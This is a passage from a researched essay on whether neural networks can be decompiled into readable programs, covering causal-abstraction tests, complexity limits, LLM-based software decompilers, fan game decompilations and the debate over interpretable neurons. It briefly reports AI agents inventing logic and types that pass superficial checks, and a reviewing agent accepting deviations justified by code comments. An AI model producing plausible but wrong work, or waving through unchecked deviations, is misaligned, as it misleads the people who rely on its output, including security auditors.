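For the five TinyLlama blocks Andric lists, the calculated limits on $L_j$ range from about 160,000 to 600,000. An error of 0.01 passing through two blocks with a factor of 200,000 each could grow to 400 million, whereas the largest error Andric observed anywhere was about 2. The theorem also requires each $\varepsilon_i$ to hold for every input, but Andric measured them only on the test prompts. The theorem would be more useful for a readable replacement of a single block, but the worst-case errors would still multiply.

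### Same outputs, different mechanism

Even a perfect match on outputs doesn't show that the program and the network compute them in the same way. An auditor may not care about the difference if the check covered every input that can occur. But most checks cover only some inputs, and a program that also matches the network's mechanism is a better guide to its outputs on the rest.

Interchange interventions test the mechanism. They come from the theory of causal abstraction, in which a program describes a network correctly if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a proposed program first computes `s = a + b` and then `s + c`. The test for `s` goes as follows:

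1. Choose the activations that are supposed to store `s`.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the chosen activations with those from the second input.
4. Make the same swap in the program. There, `s` becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

A network that adds `b` and `c` first would give the same sums in normal use, but swapping its intermediate result would give 1 + 14 = 15, which reveals the difference. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of swap to train the InterpBench networks.

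Sun and Toneva point out that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. In the extreme case, a program whose only variable is the final answer passes at the last layer of any accurate network, because swapping everything there swaps the answers. The test is more informative if the program has several intermediate variables and researchers specify where each one should be before seeing the results. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm.

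Their own method compares networks without naming an algorithm. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task. A variant should still use its parent's algorithm. If the other network uses that algorithm too, its internal representations should be closer to the variant's about as often as the parent's are, which gives a score near 1. If the parent's are always closer, the score is 0.

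Besides the networks based on RASP programs, Sun and Toneva tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that findings about a small Pythia model could apply to a larger one. However, Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside circuits that others had already found, so the method still relied on earlier interpretation.

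### What no method can do efficiently

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, although the theoretical results hold only under specific conditions. Katz and colleagues state that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer.

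The reason is that ReLUs can imitate logic. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Similar expressions for "and" and "not" can turn any logical formula into a network, so finding an input that makes the network output 1 means solving the formula. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to pairs of ReLU networks. Deciding whether their outputs ever differ by ε or more is NP-complete, and proving that they never do is coNP-complete, which is the matching class for proofs that no counterexample exists. A program that uses only linear arithmetic and ReLUs is itself such a network, so this covers some comparisons with programs too. But these are worst cases, and Reluplex shows that real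 networks can be much easier.

For recurrent networks, whether equivalence can be decided depends on numerical precision. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows this for networks that assign a weight to every string and have one hidden layer of ReLUs. If the network's numbers can have unlimited digits, no algorithm can always decide whether it is equivalent to a probabilistic finite automaton. A single such number can store a stack of data, so the network can simulate any computer program, and checking equivalence would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Even with a limit on string length, the problem is EXP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially.

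Approximate equivalence is easier to check if each model assigns strings probabilities that add up to 1. To determine whether any string's probability differs by more than 0.01 between the models, an algorithm can compare strings one by one until those checked account for at least 99 percent of the probability in both models. No remaining string can have a probability above 0.01 in either model, so none can differ by more than that. The algorithm always finishes, but it may have to check an enormous number of strings. When restricted to strings up to a given length, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with finite precision.

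Real networks have finite precision, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them directly. A recurrent network with 50 hidden numbers of 16 bits each is a finite automaton, but it can have up to $2^{800}$ states.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, for certain families of languages, a transformer can be exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent recurrent network and doubly exponentially smaller than the smallest equivalent automaton. Their result applies to transformers with fixed precision in which every head attends to exactly one position.

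The proof uses counters. A small transformer can check that a string lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, because a head can look back at the previous number and check that the current one is 1 higher. A more elaborate version with a size parameter $n$ accepts only strings at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols long, though the transformer grows only polynomially with $n$. For $n = 6$, that is more than $10^{19}$ symbols. The shortest string an automaton accepts is no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to this transformer would need at least that many states.

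This rules out finite automata as a compact target for decompiling every transformer, but it doesn't rule out short programs. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the same counters with small programs in a version of RASP, and the rule "each number is 1 higher than the last" is also short in Python. But a more expressive language doesn't make checking easy. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with their size. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact transformers with ordinary softmax attention can be, and whether training ever finds compact ones.

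## What the decompilation of ordinary software teaches

Programmers have been decompiling ordinary software since the 1960s, and interpretability researchers often compare their work to it. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the comparison to define the field. Software should be the easier case because a person wrote the original program, so problems that are still hard in software will probably be at least as hard in networks.

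### What a compiler discards

This C function adds up the scores of all players who still have lives left in a game:

```c
struct player { int score; int lives; };

int total_score(struct player *team, int size) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < size; i++)
        if (team[i].lives > 0)   /* skip players who are out */
            total += team[i].score;
    return total;
}
```

A compiler translates it into machine code, a row of bytes that encode very simple instructions. Written out as text, with explanations added on the right, a simplified version looks like this:

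```
      mov  eax, 0       ; set eax to 0
      mov  ecx, 0       ; set ecx to 0
top:  cmp  ecx, esi     ; compare ecx with esi
      jge  done         ; if ecx is at least esi, jump to "done"
      cmp  [rdi+4], 0   ; compare the number at address rdi+4 with 0
      jle  next         ; if it is 0 or less, jump to "next"
      add  eax, [rdi]   ; add the number at address rdi to eax
next: add  rdi, 8       ; move rdi forward by 8 bytes
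      add  ecx, 1       ; add 1 to ecx
      jmp  top          ; go back to "top"
done: ret               ; return the answer in eax
```

Names such as `eax` stand for registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. At the start, `rdi` contains the address of the first player and `esi` contains the number of players.

The machine code has no comments and none of the programmer's names. Each player is now just an eight-byte block holding two four-byte numbers, and the `for` loop has become a comparison and two jumps. With optimization on, the compiler may also repeat the loop's body several times to save jumps, paste the function into every place that calls it, or delete code that has no effect. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of decompilers based on language models, point out that many source programs can produce the same machine code. A decompiler therefore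 can't determine which of them the programmer wrote.

### How a decompiler rebuilds the code

Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace the design of most traditional decompilers to work by Cifuentes in the 1990s. The main stages are:

1. Disassembly turns the bytes back into instructions. Mistakes can happen here if the program mixes data with code, or computes the destination of a jump while it runs.
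2. The decompiler translates the instructions into an intermediate language, so that the later stages work for any processor.
3. It builds a control-flow graph, which groups instructions that always run together and records which group can follow which. In the example, the jump back to "top" forms a cycle, so there must be a loop.
4. Data-flow analysis traces where the program sets and uses each value. `eax` starts at 0, grows inside the loop and contains the result at the end, so it becomes a single variable.
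5. Type recovery infers what kind of data each variable contains. The code reads four-byte numbers at the address in `rdi`, so `rdi` is probably a pointer to whole numbers.
6. Structuring replaces the jumps with `while` and `if`. Any jump that fits no such pattern stays in the code as a `goto`.

For the example, the output of Ghidra, a decompiler from the US National Security Agency, would look roughly like this:

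```c
int FUN_00101139(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = 0;
    int iVar2 = 0;
    while (iVar2 < param_2) {
        if (0 < param_1[1])
            iVar1 = iVar1 + *param_1;
        param_1 = param_1 + 2;
        iVar2 = iVar2 + 1;
    }
    return iVar1;
}
```

The decompiler made up all the names, and the function's name is its address. The code computes the same result as the original. A patient reader could work out that it adds up the first number of each pair whose second number is positive, but nothing in the code indicates that the numbers are scores and lives.

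### Whether the output works

Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures of success in 22 papers. Most papers report whether the recovered code compiles and whether it then passes a set of tests. A much stricter measure is whether recompiling the code with the original compiler and settings produces identical machine code.

Language models have made decompiled code much easier to read. *LLM4Decompile* (2024) introduced a series of open models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, which either translate assembly (machine code written as text) directly or clean up Ghidra's output. Its successor, *SK2Decompile* (2025), recovers the structure first and the names afterwards. Agent4Decompile, from 2026, repeatedly repairs its code using compiler errors and the results of running it. Kohli and colleagues tested these and other methods on 500 C functions, each compiled in 90 ways for different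 processors and optimization levels, with and without symbol names. Five of the results were:

| Method | Compiles and can be called | Passes tests | Identical machine code | Readability compared with Ghidra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's output | 42% | 26% | 14% | +0.10 |
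| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% | −0.47 |

The last column uses an automatic readability index, and positive numbers mean the code is more readable than Ghidra's. Agent4Decompile's code works most often but is barely more readable than Ghidra's, probably because repairs add defensive code. LLM4Decompile does far better when Ghidra has already done the traditional analysis. The share of functions that passed their tests fell with each higher optimization level.

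These figures probably understate what the best current models can do, because Agent4Decompile and FidelityGPT ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model much smaller than frontier models.

Passing tests can also be misleading, as Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, demonstrate with a function called `decode6`. It converts an index into a position on a grid made of vertical bands. Every band is six cells wide except the last, which can have a different width. On a grid 16 cells wide and 8 high, two full bands contain 96 cells and the last band is 4 cells wide. Index 100 is therefore 4 cells into the last band, so the original function computes

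$$x = 2\cdot 6 + (4 \bmod 4) = 12, \qquad y = 7 - \frac{4}{4} = 6.$$

SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both widths. Once it has set this variable to 4 for the last band, it treats the first two bands as 4 cells wide too. It then subtracts only 64 cells instead of 96, which leaves 36:

$$x = 2\cdot 4 + (36 \bmod 4) = 8, \qquad y = 7 - \frac{36}{4} = -2.$$

This position is outside the grid. The function still passed all ten tests supplied with it, because none of them reached the last band. Liu and colleagues generated 100 new inputs. SK2Decompile's version was right on 70 of them, while the output of Ghidra and of Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, was right on all 100.

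They found the same pattern in 291 functions from real projects. LLM4Decompile raised the share of Ghidra's output that compiled from 75 to 90 percent, but the share that behaved like the original on every input they tried fell from 74 to 62 percent. In 25 of 287 functions with known security flaws, LLM4Decompile's version no longer crashed on an input that crashed the original, so an auditor who relied on the decompiled code could miss the flaw.

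Liu and colleagues trace many of these errors to how the two kinds of decompiler deal with missing information. Ghidra leaves visible placeholders such as `undefined4` when it can't determine a type. Language models tend to replace them with plausible inventions. When functions from real projects compiled, 53 percent of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Difficult functions may cause both the inventions and the errors, so this doesn't prove that the inventions cause the errors.

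### Whether people understand it

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested whether better names help people understand decompiled code. They gave 40 people with reverse-engineering experience four short decompiled functions and asked questions such as what value a variable would have at a certain line. For each function, participants saw at random either plain Hex-Rays output or a version with names and types suggested by a machine-learning tool. Participants preferred the suggested names but did not perform measurably better with them. Similarity between the suggested and original names, which researchers commonly use to evaluate such tools, did not predict understanding either.

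An assistant that also explains code can help more, at least for beginners. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyze two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. With help, novices earned about 98 percent more points for understanding per unit of time, which brought them to the experts' level. Experts gained little, and the model's invented answers sometimes misled them.

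More recent models can do the analysis alone. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models the same two programs and graded their write-ups out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0 points, while the ten best human participants averaged 6.7 and 5.5. The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the top humans.

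Doria and colleagues also repeated the test with the original source code instead of decompiled code, which raised the average score of the nine models by 0.8 points on one program and 0.6 on the other. The gain for the three frontier models was not statistically significant, but there were only five runs per model, and two of the three were already close to full marks on the first program, so it is unclear how much the missing names lowered these models' scores. Both programs were small and used standard encryption methods that a model could recognize. Larger programs may not fit into a model's input. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, 2 to 39 percent decompiled to more than one million tokens, depending on the group.

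### Rebuilding a game byte for byte

Fans of old video games have decompiled whole programs exactly. Their usual goal is a "matching" decompilation, C code that compiles to the same bytes as the original game. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes how contributors split the game into assembly files that they can reassemble into an identical copy, then replace the assembly with C one function at a time. After each replacement, they compile the function and compare its bytes with the original's. If the bytes are the same, the behavior must be too, so they don't need to test inputs or prove equivalence.

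The fan-made source code of *Super Mario 64* came out 24 years after the 1996 game (Godfrey, *Super Mario Decompiled*, 2020). It reproduces the original exactly, but the project page still lists the naming and documentation of the code as in progress. The team that decompiled *The Legend of Zelda: Majora's Mask* needed more than three years to match every function (Android Authority, *Goodbye, emulators*, 2024). When they finished, the project's leader said there was still code to clean up and "plenty of documentation left" (Nintendo Life, 2024).

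*Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) describes one such project. *Snowboard Kids* has 2,145 functions. A script that ran an automatic decompiler on 1,830 of them produced only 17 exact matches. AI agents did much of the remaining work, but about 5 percent of the successful changes involved human experts. Finding C code that a particular 1990s compiler would turn into the same instructions was usually harder than working out what a function did, because tiny changes could make the compiler assign registers differently. The compiler's source code was not available, so the community had to reverse engineer the compiler as well.

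The project took 84 days, while Lewis had spent 596 days on the game's sequel. Lewis credits AI for only part of the difference, since the sequel is larger and decompiling it first had provided a lot of experience. A human team finished another game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days. Even so, AI has changed this hobby quickly. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that one reverse-engineering community closed in October 2026 because AI had made the work too easy.

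An attempt to have AI agents decompile a first-person shooter shows why the byte comparison matters. Heumann (2026) reports in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that the agents had covered about 80 percent of the game after a month. The game started and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used wrong types, invented some logic and left out other parts. A reviewing agent often accepted deviations because comments in the code justified them. Heumann's team then added an automatic check of each function against the original. By October, 83 percent of the functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

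### What carries over to networks

Olah's 2022 essay comparing a network's parameters to a compiled binary also compares the network's features to variables. A reverse engineer has to work out which bytes in memory belong together and what they represent. Someone studying a network has to divide its activations into features in the same way. Olah argues that this may be the central task of interpretability. A reader can use code to understand a program's behavior on far more inputs than anyone could examine, but only if they know what the variables mean.

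Experience with software shows that people can recover a program's behavior exactly and still not know what its parts are for. The same happens with networks. The Transformer Program for recognizing names matched its network exactly, but its values had uninformative labels such as `V03`.

Decompiling either software or a neural network requires inferring missing names, and a plausible guess can hide an error. Claude made a similar mistake when it had to repair small control networks. It usually replaced what they had learned with a textbook controller. A decompiler for networks should probably leave visible placeholders where it is unsure, as Ghidra does, and each part of its output should pass an automatic check before anyone relies on it.

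Optimized software is harder to decompile because the compiler rearranges code for speed without regard to readability. Training doesn't normally reward readability either. Some programmers deliberately obfuscate their software, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Rotating a transformer's residual stream would have a similar effect, and ordinary training can end up with any rotation, so a network can be obfuscated unintentionally.

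### Where the comparison fails

Decompilers work as well as they do because people build software from familiar parts. Hex-Rays uses a collection of signatures to recognize standard library functions. The game *Snowboard Kids* contained more than a hundred pieces of a Nintendo library, and versions of that library's source code were available online. Decompilers trained on Tracr's output had a similar advantage because all their examples were built from known RASP operations.

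Kohli and colleagues' results suggest how much this familiarity matters. They asked a language model to turn Ghidra's output into working C, with one chance to fix compiler errors. It succeeded for 59 percent of programs originally written in C, but only 29 percent of those written in Fortran, 27 percent in C++ and 10 percent in Rust. This is partly because Ghidra produces C-like code whatever the original language. Rust programs also contain safety checks that are hard to express in plain C. People designed and documented all of these languages, but nobody has documented the idioms of a trained network.

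Trained networks also can't be checked by comparing bytes. A fan who proposes C code for a function can compile it with the original compiler and see at once whether the bytes match. Researchers can't check a proposed program against trained weights this way, because gradient descent doesn't take a program as input. Tracr can compile the program into weights, but they would look nothing like the trained ones even if the program were correct. Researchers therefore rely on the weaker checks described earlier, such as comparing outputs and swapping activations.

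Networks also differ from compiled software in how they store variables. Compilers often reuse a register, for example to hold a counter and later an address. Data-flow analysis can separate the two uses because they happen at different times. In superposition, a single neuron can take part in several features at once, each with its own strength, so separating them by time doesn't work. Olah calls neurons with several meanings a really tricky problem for reverse engineering. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, questions the more basic assumption that each feature is a single number and that the features together form a complete set of building blocks for the activations. If this assumption is wrong, a list of named variables may not be the right format for describing a network.

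Bushnaq also suggests that destroying 95 percent of the circuits in a large language model might barely change its output, because the remaining 5 percent could be enough to predict most common words. A decompiled program could therefore match a large model on most text and still leave out most of what the model does. This risk is smaller in a byte-for-byte game decompilation project, where every missing function shows up as unfinished.

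However, a network can have an orderly structure without a programmer. Olah points out that software stores data in simple layouts partly because they suit the hardware, not only because programmers like them. A processor works on whole bytes, which favors keeping related information in the same byte. Activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which can similarly make a network more likely to represent a feature with its own neuron.

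The small transformers decompiled so far also suggest that training can produce the same parts repeatedly. On two of Huang and colleagues' tasks, every network decompiled to the same short program, and induction heads appear in both small transformers and language models. Parts like these could serve as the idioms that decompilers need, and researchers could collect them in a library like the signatures in Hex-Rays. Huang and colleagues' library of primitives is an early version, although most operations in their programs matched nothing in it.

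## Whether a program taken from a frontier model could be read

A program that replaced a frontier language model would have to contain the model's facts as well as its procedures. If the model can name the birthplaces of a million people, those birthplaces must be somewhere in the program. This makes it possible to estimate the program's length before writing it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Suppose a frontier model has 1 trillion weights and uses all of this capacity, and each line of the program records one fact. Picking one person out of 10 billion takes about 33 bits and picking one town out of 100,000 takes about 17, so a line that gives someone's birthplace holds about 50 bits. The number of lines is then

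$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{weights} \times 2\ \text{bits}}{50\ \text{bits per line}} = 4\times 10^{10}.$$

At 40 billion lines, the program would be about 1,000 times as long as the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines, and 20 times as long as Google's entire codebase in 2015, which had about 2 billion. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than 1,200 years. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since developers rarely publish the size of their best models and a model may not fill its capacity, but even 1 percent of it would be as long as ten Linux kernels.

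This rules out a short program for the whole model. At 50 bits per line, 10,000 lines can hold at most 10,000 such facts. Some parts of the model might still become short programs, or the whole model might become an enormous program that people search and query, much as Google's engineers use a codebase that none of them has read in full.

One could also move the facts into a database and read only the procedures, but facts and procedures may be hard to separate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. A database would store these as two unrelated rows, but in the network they share a neuron. Changing a single fact also usually means changing many neurons.

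### The dispute over neurons

Both of the weaker claims depend on finding variables that people can name. Many researchers gave up on neurons, the obvious candidates, because they seemed polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, but the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can have other causes. For example, suppose a network with two neurons stores two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons, and a simple rotation separates them.

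In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis. Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network is trained with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. He also revisited a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later use, but he now says that no later neuron recovers it from the dog neurons.

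He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

Neurons in current language models usually have the form

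$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Because the activation $a$ can be positive or negative, Cammarata treats each neuron as having two "poles" that can do different jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and 7 percent have two related ones. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

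He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. This is a serious difficulty. The link between "diy" and "do it yourself" is clear, but a lenient judge could find a link between almost any two triggers. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better test, since it can show whether one use grew out of the other.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small "experts", and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss (how badly it predicts text) by 2.9 percent.

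They also had AI agents describe each neuron they examined, and tested the descriptions in three ways. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this is an easy test that a vague description such as "sports" would often pass. The second model could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Finally, it could simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73 percent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. This last test is the most relevant to decompilation because it uses the description in place of the neuron inside the model.

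### The replies

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of enthusiasm, but several researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

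In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

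| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for a single token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The share is the better measure of how selective neurons are, but the number needed matters more to someone who has to follow a computation. At one neuron per second, checking all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take more than three days.

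The Qwen figure also omits the model's "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent, or to 12 percent if the strongest neurons are chosen from the shared expert and the other experts together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this also applies to the Qwen model.

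A 2.9 percent rise in loss is not necessarily small, either. In a 2024 discussion of other interpretability tools, Bushnaq pointed out that a slight increase in loss can cancel out a large part of a model's training. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0 and rises by 2.9 percent. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law has a floor of 1.69, so the avoidable part of the loss grows from 0.31 to about 0.37. Under that law, this is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute. This is only an illustration, because Qwen's own curve may be quite different, and Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the right curve is usually hard to find.

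The best independent support for neurons comes from a comparison with transcoders, which are learned substitutes for MLPs that use a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are copies of individual neurons, even though researchers had adopted transcoders because neurons seemed unreadable. Across 13 transcoders, these copies typically made up around half of the active features in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and corresponded less closely to what the MLP computes. If a decompiler used those features as variables, the program could change with the transcoder's random starting point.

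Some of their results count against neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range of activations. Early layers contained few copies. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A program that used only neurons as variables would probably have no single variable for such a phrase.

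Neurons may be less readable in older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early example, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Cammarata could reply that early architectures made neurons messy, as he says happened in InceptionV1. The evidence suggests that neurons in modern models are much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023, at least when strongly active. It doesn't rule out superposition, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

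### Parts that people can already read

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the best-known attempt to follow a computation through a large model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLPs with transcoder features and ran a single prompt. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, and removed the weak connections. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas activating first and then promoting "Austin".

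The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results without transcoders. It identifies small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, and altering these neurons could change the model's answer. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly on short template sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars".

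A graph of this kind explains one prompt, but a program has to work for any input. Arora and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed at their values on that prompt, so the graph can show that a head copied "Dallas" but not why it attended there. A program needs a rule for where each head attends, like the selectors in D-RASP.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for parts that a model reuses across many prompts. Their method has four steps:

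1. Run Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and estimate which neurons in each layer had the most influence on the predicted next token.
2. Link neurons that are influential on the same prompts more often than chance would explain.
3. Divide the resulting network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. On new prompts, delete each group to see whether the prediction changes, then keep the group and delete almost everything else in the same MLP layers to see whether the prediction survives.

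One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured how much each deletion changed the model's probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same.

| Change to the MLPs in those six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Delete the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Delete everything except four neurons that are nearly always influential | 3.15 |
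| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

The rule uses only six of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers. A programmer would write it in one line, but the network implements it as a kind of vote among those neurons. One of them can reproduce most of the behavior alone (with a KL divergence of 0.68), yet deleting it makes almost no difference if the other five remain. A decompiler has to choose between the one-line rule, which is easy to read, and the vote, which is closer to the mechanism. The two could give different answers if someone later modified the network or found an input that affected several of the neurons.

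Groups like this explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. They explained the contributions of at least 12 layers on 3.3 percent of new prompts. Most of the groups do simple things. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3 percent of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, while retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, made up 3.7 percent. The method looks only at the last position of each prompt, so it can't find computations that pass information between positions. It may have missed many groups, so the 10.3 percent is not an upper limit.

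Models can also be trained to have readable parts. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the circuit for each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

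In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two MLP neurons and one attention head, connected through five numbers in the residual stream. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double from single. The head uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the second, which translates directly into code:

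```
i = position of the opening quotation mark
output = kind[i]
```

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models achieved a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned translations between the two, but described the results as preliminary. For now, the method is closer to Transformer Programs than to a decompiler for frontier models.

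### From readable neurons to a program

Correct one-sentence descriptions of every neuron in a model would still fall far short of a program. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply that it has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, or one for every 20,000 weights. At 2 bits per weight, the weights can store 5,000 bytes per neuron. A 100-character sentence takes up at most 100 bytes, or 2 percent of that.

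Some of the remaining 98 percent may be noise or unused capacity, but it also includes what a program needs in order to run, such as exactly how strongly each neuron activates, how much it changes the score of each possible answer, and which tokens each attention head attends to. Suppose one neuron detects mentions of France and another raises the scores of capital cities. These descriptions suggest the answer "Paris", but a third neuron might raise the score of "Lyon" because the text is about silk, and the model's answer then depends on how much each neuron changes the scores.

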